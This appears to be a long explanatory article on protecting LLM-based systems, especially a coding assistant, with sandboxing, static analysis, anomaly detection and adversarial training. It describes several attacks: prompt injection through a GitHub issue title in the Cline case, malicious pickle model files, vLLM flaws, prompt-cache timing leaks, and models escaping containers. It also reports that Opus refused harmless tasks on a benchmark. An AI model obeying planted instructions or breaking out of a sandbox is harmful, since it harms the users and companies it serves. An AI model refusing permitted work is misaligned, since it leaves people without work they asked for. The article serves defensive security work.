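# Protecting systems built on language models with sandboxing, code checks, anomaly detection and adversarial training

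## The system to protect and the attacks on its model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a sequence of text continues. On its own, it can only produce text. Companies now connect LLMs to documents, databases, web browsers and code interpreters. The result is an integrated LLM system, whose output has effects outside the chat. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats to deployed systems, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) argue that a security assessment has to cover weaknesses in the model and in every other component, from the user interface to the database.

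A security layer is the set of controls that a builder places around and inside the model. It can combine four defences. Isolation puts the model and its code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Static analysis examines generated code without running it. Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal use, and adversarial training trains the model on attacks generated against it. How much each defence helps depends on how a request moves through the system and where an attacker can interfere with it.

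### How a request becomes an action

An example of a system to protect is a software company's coding assistant. It reads bug reports that anyone on the internet can file, writes and runs Python, holds credentials for the company's code repository and can send messages to staff. An engineer asks it to reproduce the crash in the latest report and propose a fix.

The orchestrator, which is ordinary software, first assembles the model's input. It starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), adds the engineer's request, then fetches and appends the bug report. The system prompt and the request are trusted instructions, while the report is untrusted data because a stranger wrote it. The model then produces text that may include a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a script or send a message. The orchestrator carries out the call and adds the output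 to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model produces no more tool calls. By then the assistant may have run a dozen scripts, pushed a change to the repository and notified a colleague.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of such systems to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The orchestrator records which passage came from the engineer and which from the stranger, but the model receives a single run of text. Labels can mark the stranger's part, and training can teach the model to respect the labels, but nothing in the architecture enforces them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu,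 2026) describes it as an upside-down chain of command. Developer, operator, user and environment should have authority in that order, yet most agents implicitly give text from the environment a high level of trust.

The connections between components need rules too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, modelled OpenAI's GPT-4 service as information flowing between the model, a code sandbox, web tools and the page the user sees. They checked whether each flow was constrained and whether the constraint held up under attack. They found that files a user uploaded in one session could be read from another. The fault was in the sandbox, so training the model would not have fixed it.

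### The hijacking of Cline's triage agent

An attack of this kind has already happened to a coding agent. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist such attacks, cites it as its opening example. In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent would then analyse it with access to a command shell.

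The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on January 1, 2026. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. On a copy of the repository, he tried titles that told the agent to install a helper package before continuing its work, and the agent complied every time. Installing the package ran a script chosen by the attacker, which the model had no chance to inspect.

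The agent's formal permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. However, it shared a cache of build files with the nightly release job, which held the tokens for publishing new versions. An attacker who could run code in the triage job could plant tampered files in the cache and wait for the release job to load them.

Someone apparently carried out this attack. Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) describes an issue he recovered from a public archive. It was dated January 28, and its title carried such an instruction, copied from Khan's test repository. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour of Khan's public disclosure on February 9, but deleted the wrong token. On February 17 an unknown party used the remaining token to publish a tampered release of Cline's command-line tool. The release was available for about eight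 hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The only addition was a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Bargury thinks this was more likely a bug hunter's demonstration than a malicious campaign. He has high confidence that the issue is linked to the stolen token, although this is partly inference because the attacker deleted the scripts.

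Cline wrote that giving a model a shell while it processes strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The company's assistant is more exposed than Cline's agent was because it holds repository credentials itself, so an attacker would not need to go through the cache.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks on the serving software

A direct model attack targets the model through its input or the software that runs it. The main types differ in who the attacker is, and therefore in what a defender can do.

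In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who designs an input to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as working malware. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, catalogues the methods: ciphers, translation, splitting a harmful request into innocent pieces, and long conversations that escalate a little at each turn. The attacker wants a capability that the system's owner has withheld, and the people harmed may well be outside the company.

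In prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker controls something that the assistant will read, such as a bug report, and never needs to converse with the assistant. The attacker can misuse whatever the assistant can do on the engineer's behalf, such as leaking source code, altering the repository or sending a convincing message to a colleague. NIST also uses the term for "direct" prompt injection, where the user overrides the system prompt, while Chen and colleagues exclude attacks by malicious users and study only attacks through data. The narrower sense is more useful to a builder, because a system that tracks where each passage came from can treat the bug report as untrusted and still follow the engineer's instructions.

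NIST likens the underlying flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that the analogy is helpful. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* points out that detection, labelling and training all try to impose this separation on a technology that does not contain it, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with some authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. By this reasoning, the builder should assume that some injections will succeed and give the model less authority. That seems right for the coding assistant even if training makes injections rare, since the company could lose its repository to a single successful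 one.

The third target is the inference server, the program that loads the model's weights, accepts requests over a network and returns the output. It has bugs like any other server, and an attacker who can send it malformed requests or get it to load a tampered file may be able to run code on the machine. The attacker could then steal the weights, other users' conversations and any credentials stored there. The model's training makes no difference to this attack, because the malicious input need not reach the model as text. Moia and colleagues list published vulnerabilities in software for building and running LLMs, and mention a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that leaked users' names, email addresses and payment addresses.

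To complete the threat model, Chu describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For the coding assistant, the attacker may be an outsider who files bug reports, a user with an account, or someone who can reach the server over the network. Knowledge ranges from black-box access (the attacker sees only inputs and outputs) through grey-box (some extra signals, such as output probabilities) to white-box (the attacker has the weights). It is prudent to assume the attacker knows a lot. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the user's request, the harmless part of the data and the format that joins them, and lacks only the weights. A company that runs an openly published model should assume the attacker has the weights too. The goal may be to steal secrets, change what the system does, put it out of service or, in a jailbreak, use its abilities for the attacker's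 own purposes. The attacker may also be persistent, since nothing stops a stranger from filing hundreds of bug reports and adjusting each one based on the result of the last. A defence has to survive adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to defeat that particular defence. This threat model assumes that the model's weights are not compromised; NIST treats poisoned training data and models with built-in backdoors separately, as attacks on the training stage.

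### How to measure an attack and a defence

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacks that reach their goal | 12 of 200 hostile bug reports extract a secret: 6% |
| ASR@k | Share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds | With 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks, 7 tasks fall: ASR@800 is 8.8% |
| Benign utility | How well the defended system does its ordinary work when nobody attacks it | It completes 43 of 60 ordinary tasks: 71.7% |
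| True-positive rate | Share of attacks that a detector flags | It flags 45 of 50 attacks: 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake | It flags 20 of 10,000 harmless requests: 0.2% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless case | Attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless cases 0.5 and 0.1; the attack is higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 |

An attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a defence that stops 99.5% of single attempts loses 98% of tasks to an attacker who tries 800 times. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which helps them, but some tasks may resist every attempt. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections, Chen and colleagues still found a large gap for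 an earlier defended model: an ASR of 2.2% against a fixed attack and an ASR@800 of 78.8% against an adaptive one. Their own model had an ASR@800 of 8.8% against the adaptive attack.

Hong and colleagues show that an ASR depends on the model, the attack, the sample of prompts and the judge that decides what counts as success, as well as on the defence. A low ASR can mean that the model did not understand a garbled request, which is no evidence of safety. Judges also make mistakes. One benchmark counts an injection as successful if a particular word appears in the output, so an output containing "indicate" counts as a success when the word is "cat". Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found 67 that this rule had wrongly counted as successes.

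Benign utility is needed alongside ASR because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Chen and colleagues measured it on AgentDyn, a set of 60 ordinary tasks that require the agent to change its plan according to what it reads. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers attribute much of Opus's low score to refusals of harmless work.

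The last three measures apply to detectors. A detector typically gives each case an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from normal use, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive and false-positive rates depend on that threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate use. AUROC measures how well the scores separate attacks from legitimate use across all thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

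### What each defence can observe

Chu offers a proof that a control which reads only one kind of material gains nothing against an attack whose payload lies wholly in another. This is nearly true by definition, but real attacks tend to leave traces in several places, as the Cline attack did. The four defences would have had quite different chances against it. A model trained to resist injections might have ignored the one in the title. A detector familiar with the triage agent's habits could have flagged the installation of a package, since sorting bug reports does not require one. Static analysis of the agent's command would have found little evidence of an attack unless a rule forbade all installations, because the command looked ordinary and the hostile code was inside the package. A sandbox that shared no cache with the release job would have let the attacker into the triage job but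 confined him there, where, according to Khan, the only secret directly within reach was a key to Anthropic's API.

| Defence | Where it sits | What it can observe | What it does | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Attack on serving software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Around the inference server and around each run of generated code | Requests for files, network addresses and system functions; not the meaning of text | Limits harm | Only where the output runs as code | Yes, by limiting what a hijacked assistant can reach | Yes, as the main defence of the four |
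| Static analysis | Between the model and the code interpreter | The generated code; not what a downloaded package will do | Prevents code it recognises as dangerous from running | Only where the output is code | Only where the attack acts through generated code | No |
| Anomaly detection | At the model's input, inside the model and along the record of tool calls | Prompts, the model's internal activations, sequences of actions | Detects; prevents only if an alarm blocks the action | Yes | Yes | Little, unless it also monitors the server |
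| Adversarial training | In the model's weights | The text in the model's input | Prevents some attacks, by making the model less likely to comply | Yes, if training includes jailbreaks | Yes, if training includes injections | No |

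## Isolating the server that runs the model

Isolation comes first because the other defences offer little protection once an attacker controls the machine that runs the model. If the software company runs an openly published model on rented graphics processors (GPUs) instead of paying for a commercial API, it has to load the weights without running untrusted code, confine the inference server, keep users and applications apart, and decide how far to trust the owner of the hardware.

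Isolating the server does not change the text or tool calls that a manipulated model produces. A bug report containing malicious instructions reaches the model as ordinary text, and the server returns the resulting tool call like any other. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, an attack in which emails containing crafted prompts could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. The attack used the model's normal input and output, so isolating the server would not have stopped it.

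### Loading the weights safely

A model file contains numbers and a description of how they fit together. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner for such files, divides their formats into data-based ones, which hold values in a fixed layout, and code-based ones, which hold instructions for rebuilding Python objects. The program that loads a code-based file carries out those instructions.

The most important code-based format is pickle, which is built into Python. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments from the file. Nothing restricts the choice of function, so an attacker can name one that runs shell commands. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone sends the model a prompt. *An Empirical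 Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the developer's machine. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, researchers have found pickle files containing code that steals credentials or opens a reverse shell (a connection through which an outsider can type commands).

Weights-only formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights, so the file cannot call a function. Many publishers have not switched. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files and about 21% offered only pickle files.

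A builder who needs a pickle-only model can use PyTorch's restricted loader, which permits only a short list of approved functions and has been the default since late 2024. It rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some libraries switch it off so that their models will load. Scanners that look for known dangerous functions are weaker still. The researchers built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Their own tool analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker might also be able to combine permitted functions to cause harm. A simpler precaution is to load the file once on a disposable machine with no network and no secrets, save the weights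 as Safetensors and discard the original.

A safe format does not show who made the file. The builder should pin the exact version of the model and compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The hash should match one the publisher has posted somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file there can replace the hash too. A digital signature from the publisher is better where one exists. These checks expose a file someone has altered or uploaded under a lookalike name, but not a backdoor the publisher trained into the weights.

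The files around the weights need the same care, because a model repository can include Python code. Three flaws in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, let such code run on the server:

- vLLM ran modules named in a model's configuration file while it was still working out what kind of model it had. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) records the flaw, and Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* adds that this happened even when the operator had refused to trust remote code.
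- According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, two files in vLLM overrode the same refusal from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0.
- Before version 0.22.0, as NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes, one security check was an assertion, a debugging statement that Python skips in its optimised mode. An attacker could publish a malicious model and run code on a server that loaded it.

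The operator's setting was therefore not enough. A company can avoid relying on it by loading models only from its own storage, after reviewing or removing any Python files.

### Confining the inference server

Other flaws require only a request to a running server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes a case in which vLLM unpacked data from API users unsafely, so any user could crash the server and possibly run code on it. In NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attacker sends an invalid image and receives an error message that contains a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make memory errors harder to exploit, and the leaked address cuts the attacker's search from about 4 billion possibilities to about 8. A second bug, in the software that decodes JPEG2000 images, then lets the attacker run code. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, a crafted series of requests crashes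 vLLM's engine for every client until someone restarts it. Red Hat builds vLLM into three of its own products, so flaws like these also affect companies that never chose to install vLLM.

| Class of flaw in vLLM | What the attacker needs | Remedy | Precaution that helps before a fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a model repository runs on loading | The operator loads the attacker's model | Version 0.22.0 or later | Load only reviewed local copies |
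| Unsafe unpacking of user data | Access to the API | Version 0.11.1 or later | Let only the orchestrator call the server |
| Memory errors in image handling | A way to submit an image and see the error | Version 0.14.1 or later | Switch off image input if nobody needs it; return generic error messages |
| Crash caused by a crafted workload | Access to the server's gRPC interface, a channel for calls between programs | The vendor's update | Keep that interface private; restart crashed workers automatically |

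More flaws like these will surely appear, so it makes sense to assume that an attacker will eventually run code inside the server, and to limit what they would gain by doing so.

The server should run with only the privileges it needs, as an ordinary user inside a container or virtual machine, with read access to the weights and write access only to a scratch directory. A firewall should let the orchestrator connect to the server and block every connection the server tries to open. This stops a reverse shell and makes it much harder to steal the weights, although an intruder could still hide data in the server's responses. The server does not need the company's credentials. The repository token should be kept with the software that carries out tool calls, so that someone who takes over the server does not find it in memory.

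The tool runner, which executes the model's code, should be on a separate machine. Otherwise a malicious script in a bug report could attack the server from the inside and might reach the weights and other engineers' conversations.

Even with all these measures, an intruder in the server can still forge the model's output, including a tool call that pushes a backdoor to the repository. The orchestrator cannot distinguish such a call from a real one, so it should trust the server's output no more than a hijacked model's.

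### Keeping users apart on shared hardware

A confined server can still leak one user's data to another through the hardware or software they share. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast region of memory between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same GPU could read what the previous program had left there. One AMD card leaked about 181 MB for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the response with high precision. The attacking program could be shorter than ten lines, but the attacker also needed a copy of the victim's model.

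NVIDIA and Arm told the researchers that their devices were not affected, although earlier work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA hardware. Some manufacturers issued patches. The alternative was to rewrite every GPU program to clear its memory when it finished, which is hard to verify. It is simpler for the company not to share a GPU with anyone it does not trust to run programs on it. Users who can only send prompts cannot carry out this attack.

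Attackers may be able to exploit the prompt cache. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the input, the model computes intermediate values, which the server stores in the KV cache. If a later request begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored values and starts its response sooner. An attacker can guess how another user's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that the guess was right, and the attacker can then extend it a word at a time.

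For vLLM before version 0.9.0, OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) reports that timing differences revealed reuse of a shared beginning of only eight tokens with an AUROC of 0.99, but OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the flaw as low severity, at 2.6 out of 10. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference grows with model size and the length of the shared text, and disappears under heavy load because queueing hides it. An internal assistant that runs a large model for a few dozen engineers is therefore quite exposed, although the attacker would need an account.

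Commercial services have had the same problem. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared a cache among all their customers. In the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, only customers within the same organisation shared a cache.

A separate cache for each user would solve this, but the server would have to recompute text that everyone sends, such as the system prompt. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) proposes a less wasteful version. The server divides a prompt into blocks and looks up each one by a hash that also depends on the blocks before it. Adding a secret value for each user (a salt) to this chain gives identical text a different hash for each user from that point on, so one user's request can never match another's entry there. Adding the salt where the prompts begin to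 differ, rather than at the start, keeps an estimated 93% of the benefit of caching.

Two other designs react to suspicious behaviour. A system by Pennas and colleagues stops sharing a stretch of text once its reuse by several users looks suspicious. It achieved up to 70% more reuse than separate caches for each user, and up to 30% lower latency. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the cache shared and disguises response times when requests branch out in a pattern typical of someone testing guesses. Both designs must detect an attack in progress, whereas a salt prevents the timing signal from arising. The salt seems the better choice for the coding assistant, because the orchestrator can identify exactly where the shared system prompt ends.

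### Keeping applications apart

Applications can also interfere with one another when they share a model. In one test in *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), a malicious ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to a rival's fares, and the model did so. Both apps' instructions were in the same context window, the text that the model reads at once.

IsolateGPT, originally called SecGPT, gives each app its own instance of the model and its own memory, in a separate process called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use and passes each one the data it needs. Ordinary programs relay the messages, and injected text cannot redirect these programs as it might redirect a model. An app that needs help from another must ask through the hub, in a fixed format and with the user's permission.

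The researchers ran 1,598 attacks against this design and a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, always with a warning. The success rate with isolation depends on how often people click "allow" despite the warning, which the test did not measure.

The extra time was under 30% for 75.73% of ordinary queries. Queries that needed one app took 39.2 seconds on average instead of 32.0, while those that needed several took 65.3 instead of 30.3. In a sample of queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The timings leave out the time a person would spend on permission requests, because the test granted them automatically, but they include starting every spoke from scratch, which would be unusual in regular use.

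The design does not cover injections that stay within a single app. A hostile bug report could still take over the part of the coding assistant that reads it, though that part would have to go through the hub to message a colleague. If that part also holds the repository credentials, separating the apps does not protect the code. *ACE* (2025), a later architecture, also criticises earlier defences for trusting either the apps' descriptions of themselves or the model's choice of apps. An attacker who can influence the plan may get the wrong app selected before isolation takes effect.

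### Protecting the model from the owner of the hardware

The measures so far assume that the company trusts whoever runs the machine. On rented hardware, the cloud provider's administrators, or an attacker who has taken over the provider's software, could read the prompts and weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. For a model on an NVIDIA GPU, it works roughly as follows:

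1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never has.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and exchanges only encrypted data with the virtual machine.
3. The processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
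4. The company checks both reports, a step called remote attestation. It then sends its prompts and the key to its encrypted weights.

*C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, notes that no software on the host can forge the processor's report. But the report only shows which software started, and that software may have flaws. A copy of vLLM with the image-handling bug would pass attestation, and an attacker who exploited the bug would be inside the protected area. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that breaking into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the data before sending it to the GPU. They add that NVIDIA's system is hard for outsiders to assess because much of it is proprietary.

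Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. On NVIDIA's H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown: at a fixed request rate, throughput fell by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter one, and the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. (Their headline throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% use the slower, confidential system as the baseline.) The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so they suggest starting with 15–25% extra capacity.

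Software configuration explains part of the spread. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard software. The calculations ran at almost full speed. The delay came from sending commands to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which took about 16 microseconds per command instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step of text generation, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Recording the commands in advance and submitting them as a single unit cut the slowdown to 4%. Both researchers work for a company called Confidential.ai, but they explain where the time goes in enough detail for others to check.

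Confidential computing does not guarantee that the service stays available, since whoever controls the host can switch it off. It is also weak against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail on servers with current DDR5 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000 largely from second-hand parts, that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used the repeated patterns to recover the key that Intel's processors use for attestation. They could then forge attestation reports and present the report of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. A dishonest operator could use this method to run a customer's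 model with no protection while every check succeeded.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The customer therefore still has to trust the people with access to the building. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in one.

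## Isolating the code and commands the model produces

The tool runner needs tighter limits than the inference server because it runs whatever the model writes after reading a stranger's bug report. A harmful command may come from the stranger, a careless engineer or a mistake by the model. A sandbox should limit the damage in every case, so its rules cannot depend on judging intent.

One alternative is to ask a person to approve each command. Anthropic did this at first with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent could run largely without interruption, which cut requests by 84%.

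The orchestrator could also check each command, but NVIDIA considers such checks insufficient for coding agents. They can stop a tool call before it starts, but they have little control over the programs the call launches. The orchestrator treats a run of the company's test suite as a single tool call, even if the suite starts hundreds of other programs. All of those programs depend on the operating system, so the limits should be enforced in the operating system or below it.

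### Where each kind of sandbox draws its boundary

A program reads files, opens network connections and starts other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can refuse a request, but it has full control of the machine, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the kernel can bypass every rule it enforces. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the untrusted code can reach.

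The lightest kind of sandbox applies the operating system's access rules to an ordinary process. Claude Code works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files, can write only inside its workspace and by default has no network access. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such processes share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let one escape. It recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine to anyone who needs stronger isolation. Broad permission to read files is another weakness, because engineers' laptops hold many secrets.

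A container combines three features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a process its own view of the machine's files, processes and network interfaces. Control groups cap the processor time and memory it can use. Seccomp makes the kernel reject any system call outside an approved set. A container carries its own libraries and runs almost any Linux software unchanged. But the approved calls still go to the host's kernel, and an operator can switch off much of the protection with a single option. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, cite an industry survey in which 76% of containers made with Docker, the best-known container software, ran with elevated privileges.

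gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most Linux system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. Malicious code has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the few host calls that gVisor uses. The detour makes system calls slower. A script that spends its time on arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, while one that opens thousands of small files can slow down a lot. Some programs fail because they need a call that gVisor lacks.

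A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps its memory apart from the host's. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* explains that an attacker with full control inside the virtual machine still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs it, to reach the host, and that the hypervisor is a much smaller target than a kernel. The size of that target depends on the product. A general-purpose virtual machine imitates many devices, such as displays, disks and network cards, and each adds code that an attacker can probe. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, is a microVM, which offers only the few devices that a server program needs.

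WebAssembly isolates code at the level of the program. It is a portable instruction format that a runtime translates for the processor. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and cannot read outside it. It can call only the functions that the host program passes to it, so a module that receives no function for opening files cannot open them. But developers have to compile their software for the format. Python itself runs in WebAssembly, but many Python packages with compiled parts need adapting first. WebAssembly therefore suits an assistant that does small calculations but is a poor fit for reproducing crashes in a company's full product.

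| Sandbox | What untrusted code shares with the host | Start-up time | Slowdown while running | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, except for what the rules block | Almost none | Very small | Software already on the machine, if the rules permit what it does |
| Container | The kernel, except for the calls that seccomp blocks | Short, because the kernel is already running | Very small | Almost all Linux software |
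| gVisor | A limited set of host system calls | Short | Small for calculation, large for frequent system calls | Most Linux software |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and a few virtual devices | Longer, because a second kernel has to boot | Small for calculation, larger for disk and network use | Almost all Linux software, but little special hardware |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions the host passes in | Almost none for a small module | Moderate | Only software compiled for it |

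The slowdown depends so much on the workload that the company should time its own test suite in each candidate. Start-up time matters less if all the scripts in one task share a sandbox. With a start-up time of two seconds, a task that runs a dozen scripts would then take two seconds longer instead of 24.

Isolation also caused Anthropic problems that speed tests do not measure. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate security teams then found that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

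A microVM is the best choice for the coding assistant, which runs on the company's own servers, has to support the company's full product and executes code that strangers can influence. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) relay NCSC advice that hypervisor isolation should be the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

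### Configuring the assistant's sandbox

The type of sandbox determines how hard it is to break out. The configuration determines what malicious code can do without breaking out, and for most attackers that is the easier route. A reasonable configuration for the assistant has five parts:

1. **A disposable machine.** The orchestrator starts a fresh microVM from a fixed image for each task and destroys it when the task ends. Inside, the code runs in a container as an ordinary user.
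2. **Narrow mounts.** The sandbox contains a read-only copy of the relevant version of the repository, the bug report and an empty output folder. It has no access to home directories, other tasks or any cache that a release job uses.
3. **An outbound allowlist.** A firewall outside the microVM blocks every connection except those to an internal mirror of approved packages.
4. **Resource limits.** The host caps processor time, memory, disk space, the number of processes and the total running time.
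5. **A credential broker.** The repository token stays with a separate program, which carries out a few specific operations on the assistant's behalf.

Reusing a machine for the next task saves start-up time, but AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* warns that "reuse is not reset", because leftover files, processes or settings can carry an attack from one bug report to the next. NVIDIA also recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle, because old sandboxes accumulate code, intellectual property and secrets. Restoring a clean snapshot removes the local leftovers, but it cannot recall a sent message or undo a change to the repository.

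Cowork lets a user mount a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. In every mode, the software has to resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks whether a path is inside the approved folder. Otherwise a link inside the folder can lead outside it.

An allowlist can permit more than its designers intend. Anthropic first treated Cowork's allowlist as a list of safe destinations, including Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher then showed that an attacker could have a user's files sent to another customer's account on the same service, even though the firewall was working as designed. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist should be treated as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a domain allows everything that anyone can do there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that passes requests to the API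 only if they carry the token issued for that session.

A public code-hosting site would cause the same problem for the coding assistant, since a program that can download packages from it can often upload files too. An internal mirror that serves packages and accepts no uploads avoids this. It also avoids a limitation described in Anthropic's documentation. By default, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the client supplies, without decrypting the traffic. The company should also treat name lookups as outbound traffic and answer them only for internal names.

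Commercial filters can also have flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the start-up AIR found a weakness in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, that could let data out through an approved server. In Anthropic's experience, established components such as gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor held up, while its custom proxy failed. The mirror and the broker will be the newest parts of the company's sandbox, so they deserve the most review.

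Resource limits keep a runaway script from slowing down other users' work, and they also restrict attackers. Marchand and colleagues found that models' success at escaping from containers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they could use. Many of the attempts cost only about a dollar. An attacker has much less opportunity in a task that ends after fifteen minutes than in one that can run all night. The host has to enforce the limits, because code that gains full control inside the microVM could remove limits set there.

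The broker keeps the most valuable secret, the repository token, outside the sandbox, so code running there cannot leak it. When the assistant has a fix, it writes the change to the output folder. The orchestrator then sends the broker a request to propose the change to the repository. The broker checks that the request is for the repository and branch assigned to this task, uses the token to submit the proposal, and returns only a link. The token should permit proposing changes, but not merging or releasing them.

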